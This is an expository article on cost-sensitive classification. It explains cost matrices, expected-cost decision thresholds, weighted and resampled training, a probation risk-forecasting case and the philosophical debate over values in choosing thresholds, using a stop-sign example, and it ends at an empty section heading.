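# Unequal mistakes in supervised learning and the difficulty of stating what each one costs

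## Unequal mistakes and how a classifier takes them into account

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a self-driving car uses one to identify roadside objects, and its classes include "stop sign" and "postbox." If it labels a stop sign as a postbox (a missed stop sign), the car may run into crossing traffic. If it labels a postbox as a stop sign (a false stop), the car stops unnecessarily and the passengers lose a few seconds. Most people would readily call the missed stop sign worse, but a classifier can take that into account only if someone states how much worse it is, and people find that number hard to give.

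The example of the stop sign and the postbox is invented, but the literature on driving has a similar one. In *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) compared overlooking a person on the street with an unjustified emergency brake, and argued that the needless brake should carry a much lower cost. They found it "ethically much less evident" which numbers to use. The other standard example comes from medicine. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) uses cancer, where a false alarm leads to further tests while a missed case means that treatment stops. Methods that allow for such differences are called cost-sensitive learning.

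### What training counts as a mistake

Most classifiers of this kind are built by supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples that come with the right answer. In a textbook chapter, Runestone Academy calls the two parts of each example features (measurable properties of the input, such as the brightness of each pixel) and labels (the correct category, such as "stop sign", which a human expert or a simulation provides). The algorithm uses many such pairs to build a function that turns features into labels, and the engineers hope that the function also works on images outside the training set.

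Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss function, a number computed from the classifier's outputs and the correct labels. An image classifier usually outputs a probability for each class, and the most common loss function, cross-entropy, adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to each correct label. If the classifier gives a stop sign only a 2% chance of being a stop sign, that image adds −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. A postbox given only a 2% chance of being a postbox adds the same amount, because the formula has no term for the consequences of a mistake, such as what happens at a junction after a stop sign is missed.

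Accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly, also treats all mistakes as equal. If one classifier misses ten stop signs in a thousand images and another makes ten false stops, with no other mistakes, both are 99% accurate. Turney notes in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* that if a right answer costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1, the average cost is the ordinary error rate. Anyone who ranks classifiers by accuracy is therefore already assigning the same cost to every mistake.

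Software also tends to start with equal costs. According to MathWorks' *Misclassification Costs in Classification Learner App*, a guide to a commercial tool for training classifiers, the app assigns a cost of 1 to every mistake unless the user changes it. The guide suggests entering different costs when the user knows that they differ and by how much, for instance when calling a sick patient healthy costs five times as much as calling a healthy patient sick. The usual practice of predicting the class with the highest probability also treats all mistakes as equally costly. Chan and colleagues conclude that engineers who follow this default have already chosen the costs, whether or not they thought about them.

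### The cost matrix and the rule of lowest expected cost

Unequal costs can be set out in a cost matrix, a table giving the cost of each predicted class for each true class. For the car, the table has four cells. For convenience, we measure every cost in false stops, so a false stop costs 1 and a missed stop sign costs *r*. This *r* is the cost ratio, which is the cost of a missed stop sign divided by the cost of a false stop.

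| | The object is a stop sign | The object is a postbox |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier predicts "stop sign", car stops | 0 | 1 (false stop) |
| Classifier predicts "postbox", car drives on | *r* (missed stop sign) | 0 |

The entries can represent costs other than money. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples. Much of the later work takes its notation from this paper.

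The car has only a probability for each column, so it has to use expected costs. The expected cost of an action is the cost in each column multiplied by the probability of that column, added up across the row. Elkan's rule is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost, which can mean acting as if one class were true when another is more probable. In his example, a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. Similarly, a car can be right to stop for something that is probably a postbox.

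With two classes, the rule becomes a single cut-off. Here *p* is the probability that the object is a stop sign, *M* is the cost of a missed stop sign, *F* is the cost of a false stop, and correct answers have zero cost.

- If the car stops, it pays *F* whenever the object is a postbox, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*.
- If the car drives on, it pays *M* whenever the object is a stop sign, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*.

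Stopping is at least as cheap when (1 − *p*)*F* ≤ *pM*. Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *F* ≤ *p*(*F* + *M*), and hence *p* ≥ *F*/(*F* + *M*). Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by *F* leaves

*t* = 1/(1 + *r*).

This *t* is the decision threshold. The car should act as if there is a stop sign when the probability of one is at least *t*. When *r* is 1, *t* is 0.5, which Elkan says is the threshold that standard learning algorithms use implicitly. As *r* grows, the threshold falls towards zero and the car stops on weaker evidence.

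The derivation also shows why the units do not matter. If *M* and *F* are multiplied by the same positive constant, as in converting euros into cents, the constant cancels out of *F*/(*F* + *M*), so the threshold and every decision stay the same. Elkan adds that raising all four cells by the same amount changes no decision either. A table with four entries therefore reduces to one number, provided it meets some basic conditions of coherence, such as that a mistake always costs more than the right answer. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) applied the same threshold formula to a classifier for malicious edits. There too, once correct answers were assigned no cost, only the ratio between the costs of the two mistakes remained uncertain.

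Correct answers sometimes have a cost or gain of their own, though the stop sign example assumes they don't. The threshold then depends on the difference between a mistake and the right answer in the same column of the cost matrix. In *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making*, Perello Nieto works through a matrix in which the two mistakes cost 10 and 1 and the matching right answers bring gains of 5 and 1. The differences are 15 and 2, so the threshold is 2/(2 + 15), or about 0.12. If the right answers had brought no gain, it would have been 1/11, or about 0.09.

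### An object with a 2% chance of being a stop sign

Suppose the camera picks up something red partly hidden by a hedge, and the classifier gives it a 2% chance of being a stop sign. Stopping has an expected cost of 0.98 false stops, whatever the cost ratio *r*, and driving on has an expected cost of 0.02 × *r* false stops.

| Cost ratio *r* | Threshold *t* | Expected cost of driving on | Expected cost of stopping | Cheaper action |
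|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 | Drive on |
| 10 | about 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.98 | Drive on |
| 49 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Either |
| 100 | about 0.01 | 2 | 0.98 | Stop |
| 1,000 | about 0.001 | 20 | 0.98 | Stop |

The decision changes at *r* = 49, because the odds against a stop sign are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. The image and the classifier are the same in every row. Someone who thinks missing a stop sign is ten times as bad as a false stop wants the car to drive on, and someone who thinks it is a hundred times as bad wants the car to stop, although both would agree that missing the sign is "much worse".

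People who disagree about the ratio can still agree about what the car should do. An object with a 60% chance of being a stop sign is above the threshold for every ratio of 1 or more, so the car stops whichever of them sets it. A person who holds *r* = 10 and a person who holds *r* = 1,000 disagree only about objects with a probability between roughly 0.1% and 9%. A classifier that separates the classes very well puts few objects in that range, so the exact ratio matters less.

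The ratios in published examples also vary widely. The MathWorks guide's example of a sick patient uses a ratio of five to one, which gives a threshold of about 17%. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) use the example of pneumonia on chest X-rays and suppose that medical ethics makes a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1%. Both ratios illustrate a method, and neither source derives its ratio from patient data.

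Changing the costs can have a large effect on a real system even when the trained model stays the same. Chan and colleagues took an existing neural network that labels every pixel of a street photograph and measured how well it detected people in the part of the picture where there is usually road. With equal costs, it found 95.0% of the pixels that showed a person, and 89.9% of the pixels it labelled "person" were correct. The researchers then applied a cost matrix in which mistaking a person for road cost 1,000 times as much as the reverse, with further weights for other kinds of object. The network now found 99.8% of the person pixels, but only 41.1% of its "person" labels were correct. The researchers set the costs ad hoc, so the result doesn't show which matrix is correct, but it gives an idea of how many false detections a car may have to accept in order to miss very few people.

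All of this arithmetic assumes that the 2% is calibrated, meaning that 2% of the objects given that probability are stop signs. If 5% of them are, the true odds are 19 to 1, and the decision should flip at *r* = 19 instead of 49. Such errors are common in some methods. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent of one another within each class, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 while still ranking the cases in the right order. For those he recommends finding a workable threshold by trial. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* did this and found that the threshold with the lowest cost in practice was consistently higher than the one from the formula.

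### More classes, varying costs and the option to abstain

A real car has to distinguish far more than two kinds of object. The rule of lowest expected cost still applies, but a single threshold no longer describes it, and the number of costs grows quickly, since *n* classes allow *n* × (*n* − 1) possible mistakes. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades every confusion of one sign with another in two collections of traffic sign images as 0, 1 or 2, where a higher grade means a more dangerous mistake. One of the collections, a German benchmark, has 43 classes, so there are 1,806 possible mistakes. A three-point scale makes the job manageable, but it is a coarse substitute for a cost, since a confusion with grade 2 need not do exactly twice the harm of one with grade 1. Chan and colleagues reduced the work differently, by sorting their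 19 classes into six groups and assigning costs to confusions between groups.

The cost of a mistake can vary from case to case, even within one cell of the cost matrix. Turney lists several things it can depend on, including the amount of money at stake in a fraud and the age of a misdiagnosed patient. Missing a stop sign beside a school at half past eight has a much higher expected harm than missing one on an empty farm track, but both mistakes fall in the same cell. Turney suggests splitting a class into sub-classes to capture such differences, but calls this an imperfect solution when the cost varies continuously.

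A classifier can also abstain, which means declining to classify a case or handing it to a person. Abstention enters the cost matrix as one more option with its own costs, and the same rule decides when to use it. Perello Nieto gives an example in which the two possible predictions have expected costs of 6.3 and 0.9 and abstaining costs 2, so the system should make the prediction with the expected cost of 0.9. The car might abstain by slowing down to take a second look. Suppose this costs a tenth as much as a false stop and reveals what the object is. For the object behind the hedge, slowing down then has a lower expected cost than stopping, whatever the value of *r*, and a lower expected cost than driving on once *r* exceeds 5. People who put the ratio at 10 and people who put it at 1,000 would now want the car to do the same thing, at least for this object.

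### Two kinds of failure and four views on the ratio

When a car fails to stop at a stop sign, the fault may lie in the objective its makers gave it or in what it learned. A specification problem is a failure that occurs because the stated objective differs from what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) observe in *Alignment via Generalization* that this gap can persist even when learning has gone perfectly. A modelling problem is a failure that occurs because the system predicts badly, whatever its objective.

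Researchers differ over where the cost ratio should come from and when it should be applied. Some would have people specify the costs before training, so that mistakes with higher costs count for more in the loss function (cost-weighted training). Ho (2020), for example, proposed a version of cross-entropy that uses real-world costs directly as weights. Elkan recommends training without the costs to estimate probabilities, then using the costs to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Others would learn the ratio by asking people questions or offering them choices (elicitation), although *Loss functions*, a draft textbook chapter, warns that interviews with experts and decision makers often yield at best "a kind of guess". Some deny that one correct ratio exists. One reason, which Chan and colleagues note, is that different schools of ethics may give different answers and some refuse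 to weigh lives against anything.

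## The view that the costs should be written down before training

A classifier treats all mistakes as equally costly unless someone chooses other costs. Those who want the costs written down before training therefore conclude that the people who will answer for the mistakes should choose the ratio openly. If a carmaker states that it used a ratio of 50, regulators and customers can ask why it did not use 500, which they can hardly do if the ratio is only the software's default. Engineers adjust most settings of a neural network, such as the number of layers, until the results improve, but Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function*, want experts in the field to estimate the costs once and revise them only when they have better estimates or the world has changed.

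Costs that nobody states can also be badly wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) examines the common habit of balancing a dataset so that a rare class counts for as much as a common one. It shows that the classifier with the best accuracy on the balanced data has the lowest total cost only if the cost ratio *r* equals the number of common cases per rare case. If 1% of the images show stop signs, an engineer who balances the data has in effect set *r* to 99, perhaps without knowing it.

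The view is easiest to defend in fraud and lending, where a firm can take many of the costs from its accounts. In *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning* (2020), for example, accepting a fraudulent card payment costs the amount of the payment, and an extra security check costs the price of contacting the card's owner. Elkan gives an illustrative table of a bank's gains and losses on a payment of *x* dollars.

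| | The payment is fraudulent | The payment is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bank refuses | +$20 | −$20 |
| Bank approves | −*x* | +0.02*x* |

If a bank approves a payment of *x* dollars, it loses *x* if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of *x* if it is legitimate. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, which the bank counts as a $20 loss, while refusing a fraudulent one may prevent further fraud, which it counts as a $20 gain. To minimise expected cost, the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is at least (20 + 0.02*x*)/(40 + 1.02*x*). That is about 40% for a $10 payment, 15% for a $100 payment and 4% for a $1,000 payment. The bank can take *x* and the 2% from its accounts, but someone has to judge how much annoying a customer costs. With a missed stop sign, far more of the cost is a matter of judgement.

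### Weights in the loss function

The simplest way to train with costs is to multiply each example's loss by the cost of misclassifying it. If *r* is 10 and the model gives a stop sign a 2% chance of being a stop sign, that example adds about 39 to the cross-entropy loss, while a postbox given a 2% chance of being a postbox adds about 3.9.

Suppose that a share *p* of a large group of similar-looking images are stop signs, and that the classifier gives the same output *q* to all of them. The average weighted loss for the group is

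−[*r* × *p* × ln *q* + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *q*)].

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives *rp*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), and so the loss is smallest at

*q* = *rp*/(*rp* + 1 − *p*).

When *r* is 1, *q* equals *p* and the output is an accurate probability. When *r* is larger, the output overstates the chance of a stop sign. It reaches 0.5 when *rp* = 1 − *p*, or *p* = 1/(1 + *r*), which is the same decision threshold as before. The engineer can therefore keep the usual cut-off of 0.5, and the car will stop for the same objects as under the rule of lowest expected cost. With *r* at 100, the object behind the hedge with a 2% chance of being a stop sign gets an output of about 67%. Ho and Wookey give the example of a fair coin. If heads count nine times as much as tails, the output settles at 0.9 even though the chance of heads is 0.5.

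Putting the costs into training is sure to lead to the same decisions as changing the threshold afterwards only if the classifier can learn *p* exactly, and real classifiers make errors. A model too simple to estimate every probability well will estimate some badly, and weights push it to do better where mistakes have higher costs. Resheff, Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017) make a related argument about deep networks in *Every Untrue Label is Untrue in its Own Way*. They hope that a network trained with costs will develop internal features suited to the distinctions that matter most, which changing the threshold later could not provide. This is the main technical reason for acting before training, although some experiments have found that weighting makes results worse.

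### Changing the mix of training examples

Some learning algorithms don't accept weights. Engineers can get a similar effect by changing how many examples of each class the algorithm receives, and Elkan's Theorem 1 tells them by how much. Suppose the algorithm uses a threshold *t*₀ and the engineer wants it to act as if the threshold were *t*. The number of postbox images should then be multiplied by

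[*t*/(1 − *t*)] × [(1 − *t*₀)/*t*₀].

Standard algorithms use a *t*₀ of 0.5, which makes the second factor 1. For *r* = 10, the desired threshold is 1/11, and the first factor is (1/11)/(10/11), or 1/10. An engineer with 2,000 stop signs and 50,000 postboxes should therefore keep all the stop signs and 5,000 of the postboxes.

Suppose a group of similar images contains one stop sign for every ten postboxes, so the chance of a stop sign is exactly at the threshold of 1/11. After the engineer removes nine in ten postboxes, the group has one postbox for each stop sign. The algorithm now estimates a 50% chance of a stop sign, which is where it switches from one answer to the other. The engineer must remove the postboxes at random. If most of those removed were photographed at night, the classifier would learn that red objects in the dark are usually stop signs.

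Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, note that class frequencies and error costs are interchangeable. Doubling the share of stop signs has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing one, so balancing a dataset amounts to choosing a cost ratio.

Deleting 45,000 images wastes data, but copying each stop sign ten times can lead to overfitting, where a classifier learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Ling and Sheng cite work by Zadrozny and colleagues in which duplicates had this effect. Zadrozny and colleagues instead went through the examples once and kept each with a probability proportional to its cost. With *r* at 10, every stop sign stays and each postbox has a one in ten chance of staying. Zadrozny's team then repeated the draw and combined the resulting classifiers, so postboxes left out of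 one draw could appear in another. Elkan doubted that changing the mix of training examples would have much effect on the decision trees and Bayesian classifiers he studied.

### Penalties for particular confusions

With more than two classes, a weight on each stop sign can't distinguish between the wrong labels a stop sign might get. Ordinary cross-entropy has the same limitation, since it depends only on the probability given to the correct label. Suppose a classifier gives a stop sign a 60% chance of being a stop sign, 30% of being a postbox and 10% of being a give-way sign. Swapping the 30% and the 10% would not change the loss, even though a car would at least slow down for a give-way sign.

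Resheff and colleagues add a term to the loss that multiplies the probability of each wrong class by a penalty for confusing it with the true class, then sums the results. If "postbox" has probability 0.3 and penalty 10, and "give-way sign" has probability 0.1 and penalty 1, the term is 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.1. Swapping the two probabilities lowers it to 1.3. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much the penalties count relative to ordinary cross-entropy.

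The researchers tested the method on images of handwritten digits and photographs of objects, with ten classes each. Ten classes allow 90 kinds of mistake, and they picked between 10 and 50 of these at random for the networks to avoid. The selected mistakes became much rarer, and at moderate settings overall accuracy hardly changed. At the highest setting, 0.99, the selected mistakes fell the most, but the networks made substantially more mistakes overall.

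### The experiment with handwritten digits

Ho and Wookey tested their weighted loss on the same digits, from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images that was already an old benchmark. They built 100 datasets, each with 630 images of one digit as the rare class and 63,000 images of other digits. They imagined the rare digit as a disease, with a cost of $2,000 for a missed case and $100 for a false alarm, a ratio of 20. On each dataset they trained one network with ordinary cross-entropy and one with the two costs as weights. They then adjusted the threshold of the ordinary networks to get the best F1 score, which combines the share of rare cases found with the share of alarms that are correct.

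| | Missed cases | False alarms | Error rate | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.4 | 12.7 | 0.37% | $5.78 |
| Ordinary network, threshold chosen for F1 | 31.7 | 20.3 | 0.33% | $4.11 |
| Network trained with costs | 16.1 | 127.2 | 0.91% | $2.81 |

On average over the 100 datasets, the networks trained with costs made more than twice as many mistakes as the ordinary ones, but their total cost was about half as high.

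However, Ho and Wookey did not test an obvious alternative, which is to give the ordinary networks the threshold that follows from the costs, 1/21 or about 4.8%. Neither ordinary version used the costs, since the F1 score doesn't depend on the $2,000 or the $100. The result therefore shows that using the costs helps, but not whether they have to be used during training. The networks were also very small, with ten units in their only hidden layer.

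In a second experiment, Ho and Wookey trained 90 pairs of networks to recognise all ten digits. Each pair had its own expensive confusion, such as reading a 1 as a 2, which cost $20, while any other mistake cost $1. With the extra penalty, the average number of expensive confusions fell from 6.67 to 2.57, and the overall error rate rose from 3.56% to 3.62%. The cost per image fell by about 9%. Here too, the control networks did not use the costs when selecting their answers.

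### When a cost matrix contradicts itself

All these methods assume that the stated costs make sense together. Elkan's two "reasonableness" conditions for a two-class cost matrix require the wrong prediction to cost more than the right one for each true class. Suppose someone enters a higher cost for driving past a postbox than for stopping at it, while missing a stop sign still costs more than stopping at one. Stopping then has the lower cost whatever the object is, so the best policy is to stop for everything.

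With more than two options, a similar check applies to whole rows. If one option's cost is at least as high as another's in every column, the classifier never needs to choose it. For example, if "slow down and look again" costs as much as a full stop in every case, the car can always stop instead at no extra cost. A person who fills in such a row has probably made a mistake.

A matrix can pass these tests and still contain an accounting error. Elkan's example is the cost matrix that comes with the German credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants.

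| | The applicant would default | The applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Bank refuses the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Bank grants the loan | 5 | 0 |

The matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults and a cost of 1, for forgone profit, to refusing someone who would have repaid. But when the bank refuses a loan, no money changes hands, whatever the applicant would have done. Elkan therefore concludes that the two entries for refusal, in the top row, must be the same in any economically reasonable matrix for this problem.

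He checks this with two imaginary banks. The first has one customer of each of the four types. It loses 5 on the defaulter it lent to, earns 1 from the borrower who repaid, and gains or loses nothing on the two it refused, so its assets fall by 4. The second lends to four people who all repay, and its assets rise by 4. Any correct method of accounting has to reproduce this difference of 8, but the published matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6. The error arises because the matrix counts the missed profit of 1 as a cost when the bank refuses a good customer, but records the same profit as 0 when the bank earns it.

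Elkan's remedy is to count benefits instead of costs, and to measure them all from the bank's position before it decides. Refusing a loan is then worth 0 whether or not the applicant would have repaid, lending to a defaulter is worth −5, and lending to someone who repays is worth +1.

The error does not change which applicants the bank should refuse. Ling and Sheng show that adding a constant to one column of a cost matrix leaves every decision unchanged, and the published matrix differs from the corrected one in just this way. With either matrix, the bank should refuse an applicant when the probability of default is at least 1/6. However, a bank that used the published matrix would misstate how much it earned.

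Other slips of the same kind do change decisions. Suppose the bank records a gain of 1 for lending to a good customer and a loss of 1 for refusing one. This counts the same profit twice and raises the threshold to 2/7, or about 29%. An applicant with a 20% chance of default would then get a loan, even though the bank should expect to lose money on it.

The same question applies to the car's cost matrix, because stopping takes a few seconds whether the object is a stop sign or a postbox. If the delay costs 1 in both cases and driving past a stop sign costs 100, the threshold is 1/100. The simpler table, in which a correct stop costs nothing, gives 1/101, so the choice of baseline hardly matters when the ratio is this high.

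### A ratio chosen by officials in Philadelphia

Officials in Philadelphia have stated a cost ratio for decisions about real people. The city's Adult Probation and Parole Department supervised about 50,000 people, with up to 200 assigned to a single officer. In 2005 it asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of these people would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. The department wanted to use the forecasts to decide who should get closer supervision and more services, not to send people back to prison.

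Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, describe how the ratio came about. Only about 1.1% of the 30,000 cases in the training data led to such a charge, so a forecast of "no" for everyone would have been 99% accurate but useless. In several conversations with the researchers about the two mistakes, officials regarded a missed case as very serious. False alarms worried them less, because the main loss was the cost of extra services, which might do some good anyway. "When pushed to quantify such judgements", the officials broadly agreed on a ratio of ten to one.

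The researchers used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and sampled the two groups at different rates when building each tree. They adjusted the rates by trial and error until the ratio of false alarms to missed cases was close to the officials' ratio. The forecasts produced 1,764 false alarms and 185 missed cases, or about 9.5 to one, and correctly identified 137 people. Ratios between seven to one and twelve to one changed the results too little for the officials to object.

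According to a summary by the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, the department reasoned that a death after a missed case is worse than supervising someone more than they need. That is a good reason for a ratio above 1, but it doesn't justify 10 in particular.

The ratio fell when the department began to use forecasts for every new case. Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, describe this later system, which predicts a wider range of serious crimes, including robbery and aggravated assault. The department's leaders again started with a ratio of 10, and the resulting model labelled far more people "high risk" than the staff could supervise. After weeks of studying caseloads, the leaders decided they could handle about 15% of cases at that level, and the researchers rebuilt the model several times to meet that limit. The 2011 version produced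 11,700 false alarms and 4,468 missed cases, and Barnes and Hyatt give the final cost ratio as about 2.6.

The leaders lowered the ratio because they lacked staff, and nothing in the account suggests that they had come to see serious crime as less harmful. A defender of stated costs can reply that staff time is part of the cost of a false alarm, since an officer who watches a harmless person has less time for a dangerous one. On this reading, the leaders learned that false alarms did more harm than they had first thought.

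But the department's acceptance of 2.6 false alarms for each missed case need not mean that its leaders considered a missed case 2.6 times as harmful. The number of mistakes of each kind also depends on how rare the cases are and how well the classifier can distinguish them from non-cases. In the experiment with handwritten digits, a missed case cost 20 times as much as a false alarm, yet the networks made only about eight false alarms per missed case. The leaders' view of the relative harm may likewise have been quite different from the ratio of mistakes.

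The example supports openness, since outsiders can make this criticism only because the researchers published the numbers. It also complicates the idea that whoever bears the consequences should state the costs. Officials chose the ratio, but the false alarms affected people under supervision and the missed cases affected victims of crime.

### A million kinds of mistake

The Philadelphia officials had to agree on one number for homicide, but a classifier with 1,000 classes can make 999,000 kinds of mistake (1,000 × 999). At ten seconds each, filling in the cost matrix would take one person about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work, and few of the answers would be very reliable.

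One shortcut is to derive the costs from a tree of categories, where "bee" and "beetle" might both belong to "insects", and "insects" and "reptiles" to "animals". The distance between two classes depends on how far up the tree one has to go to find a category that contains both. Resheff and colleagues suggest that in some fields the harm of a mistake may be proportional to this distance.

They tried a simple version on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 classes in 20 groups of five. A mistake within the right group had a penalty of 1 and any other mistake a penalty of 5, so two numbers covered all 9,900 kinds of mistake. At the best setting, the share of images the network put in the wrong group fell from 25.45% to 24.01%, and the overall error rate fell slightly, from 37.36% to 36.93%. When the penalties were given much more weight, the overall error rate rose to 44.57%.

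However, the shortcut leaves out what matters most for the stop sign, the direction of the mistake. The distance between "stop sign" and "postbox" is the same in both directions, so a missed stop sign and a false stop get the same cost, *r* is 1, and the threshold for that pair goes back to 0.5. The tree can still make it worse to confuse a stop sign with a postbox than with a give-way sign.

How close two classes are in the tree is also a poor measure of how dangerous it is to confuse them. A stop sign and a sign that gives the driver priority are both traffic signs, but a car that mistakes the first for the second will enter the junction without stopping.

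The loss function that Resheff and colleagues propose allows different penalties in the two directions, so the symmetry comes only from how they filled in the matrix. An engineer could multiply each distance by a weight for the true class, which would require 1,000 judgements instead of 999,000. Sorting the classes into groups, as Chan and colleagues did for street scenes, reduces the work further, since six groups need only 30 costs. Either way, someone still has to state how much worse missing a stop sign is than stopping for a postbox.

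### Stated costs in recent work

Recent tools often require the costs in advance but don't put them into the loss function. Lombardo and colleagues use the costs to judge trained classifiers by "weighted accuracy", in which each case counts in proportion to the cost of getting it wrong. In their example, a missed case costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and 20% of cases are positive. A classifier that always predicts "no" is 80% accurate, but its weighted accuracy is about 30%. Another that finds three quarters of the positive cases is 65% accurate and has a weighted accuracy of about 71%.

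If nobody can settle on a ratio, Lombardo and colleagues propose averaging the score over a range of plausible ones. They also tested whether average costs are good enough when the true cost varies from case to case. In simulations of customers leaving a company, weighted accuracy usually ranked classifiers in nearly the same order as the true total cost did. It became unreliable when about 2% or fewer of the customers brought in more than about 60% of the revenue, because the total then depended on whether the classifier classified those few customers correctly.

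The German credit matrix is also still in use. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, an official example for the widely used software library scikit-learn, uses the dataset's five-to-one costs and cites Elkan's paper, but does not mention his objection to the matrix. It gives the theoretical threshold as 1/5, while Elkan's formula gives 1/6. The example trains an ordinary classifier first and then searches for the threshold with the lowest cost. This reduced the total cost on applicants held back for testing from 232 to 134. The selected threshold was 0.02, far below 1/6, which suggests that the classifier's probabilities were poorly calibrated.

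## The view that costs should be applied after training

In Elkan's bank example, the cost ratio changes with every card payment, and the bank can't train a new classifier for each one. But if it has a model that estimates the probability of fraud well, it can put any amount into the cost matrix and find the action with the lower expected cost. People who want costs applied after training would build every classifier this way, training it to produce calibrated probabilities and using the costs only when someone has to act.

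Applying costs after training lets people set or change the cost ratio without retraining the model. The researchers in Philadelphia rebuilt their model several times to match what the staff could handle. With a calibrated probability for each person, they could have moved the decision threshold instead. Similarly, a carmaker could use a lower threshold near schools, and two hospitals with different priorities could share a model.

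Engineers can also remove a ratio from a classifier after training with it. Autor and colleagues' formula divides each class's output by that class's weight, then rescales the results to add up to one. The object behind the hedge has a 2% chance of being a stop sign, but its stop-sign output is about 67% when *r* is 100. Dividing 0.67 by 100 gives 0.0067, the postbox output stays at 0.33, and 0.0067/(0.0067 + 0.33) is 2% again. The formula corrects the outputs, but it can't restore anything the classifier failed to learn because of the weights. The dispute over when to apply costs therefore depends largely on whether weights change what a classifier learns. Elkan doubted that they do in Bayesian classifiers, because these model each class separately, so extra stop signs in the training data change only the estimate of how common stop signs are.

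### Rudner, Jeffrey and the scientist's job

Philosophers of science had a similar disagreement in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that it is probable enough, and that threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their method, and that those who do so without noticing leave part of that method uncontrolled.

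In the terms used for classifiers, Rudner's scientist reports a label, which requires a threshold and therefore a cost ratio.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) accepted the reasoning but rejected the premise. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating a pet monkey but too low for a child. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe will fail either the vet or the doctor. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because the vet would have to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report the probability and let the vet and the doctor each weigh it against their own costs.

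Rudner had already considered this proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, so the question of how much evidence is enough comes up again. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious against his view, and he admitted further difficulties. The view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it doesn't match how science is usually presented, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. He conceded that these problems "may be fatal" to his own account, though he thought Rudner's would still fail.

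In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument has faults, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She allows for more ways of reporting a result than plain acceptance, and completes his reply about probabilities by distinguishing private from public decisions.

Jeffrey's proposal is easier to carry out with a neural network than with a human scientist, since the network already outputs a probability. Rudner's reply still applies to the engineers, who have to decide when the probabilities are accurate enough to use. Suppose the network gives the object behind the hedge a 3% chance of being a stop sign when the true figure is 2%. With a cost ratio of 10, the threshold for stopping is about 9% and the error makes no difference, but with a ratio of 40, the threshold is about 2.4% and the error makes the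 car stop when it should drive on. Whether an estimate is accurate enough therefore depends on the costs, even if the engineers never mention them.

### Why log loss leads to the true probability

Applying costs later only works if training leads to accurate probabilities in the first place. Log loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, has this property. It is the weighted loss described earlier with *r* set to 1. For a group of similar images in which a share *p* are stop signs, the slope of the average loss with respect to the output *q* is

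(*q* − *p*)/[*q*(1 − *q*)].

The slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the loss is lowest at *q* = *p*. If 2% of the images are stop signs, an output of 2% gives an average loss of 0.098, compared with 0.102 for an output of 1% and 0.110 for an output of 5%.

Statisticians call a loss function strictly proper if the true probability is always the unique best output. Some sensible-looking losses are not strictly proper, such as the absolute difference between the output and the truth, with a stop sign counted as 1 and a postbox as 0. If an object has probability *p* of being a stop sign and the network outputs *q*, the average loss is *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), which for *p* = 0.02 is lowest when *q* is 0. The network would therefore learn to output 0% for every object that was probably a postbox, and no later choice of threshold could separate an object with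 a 2% chance of being a stop sign from one with no chance.

The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, is one of many strictly proper loss functions. All of them lead a perfect learner to the same probabilities, so engineers have to choose among them.

### The cost ratios hidden in an ordinary loss function

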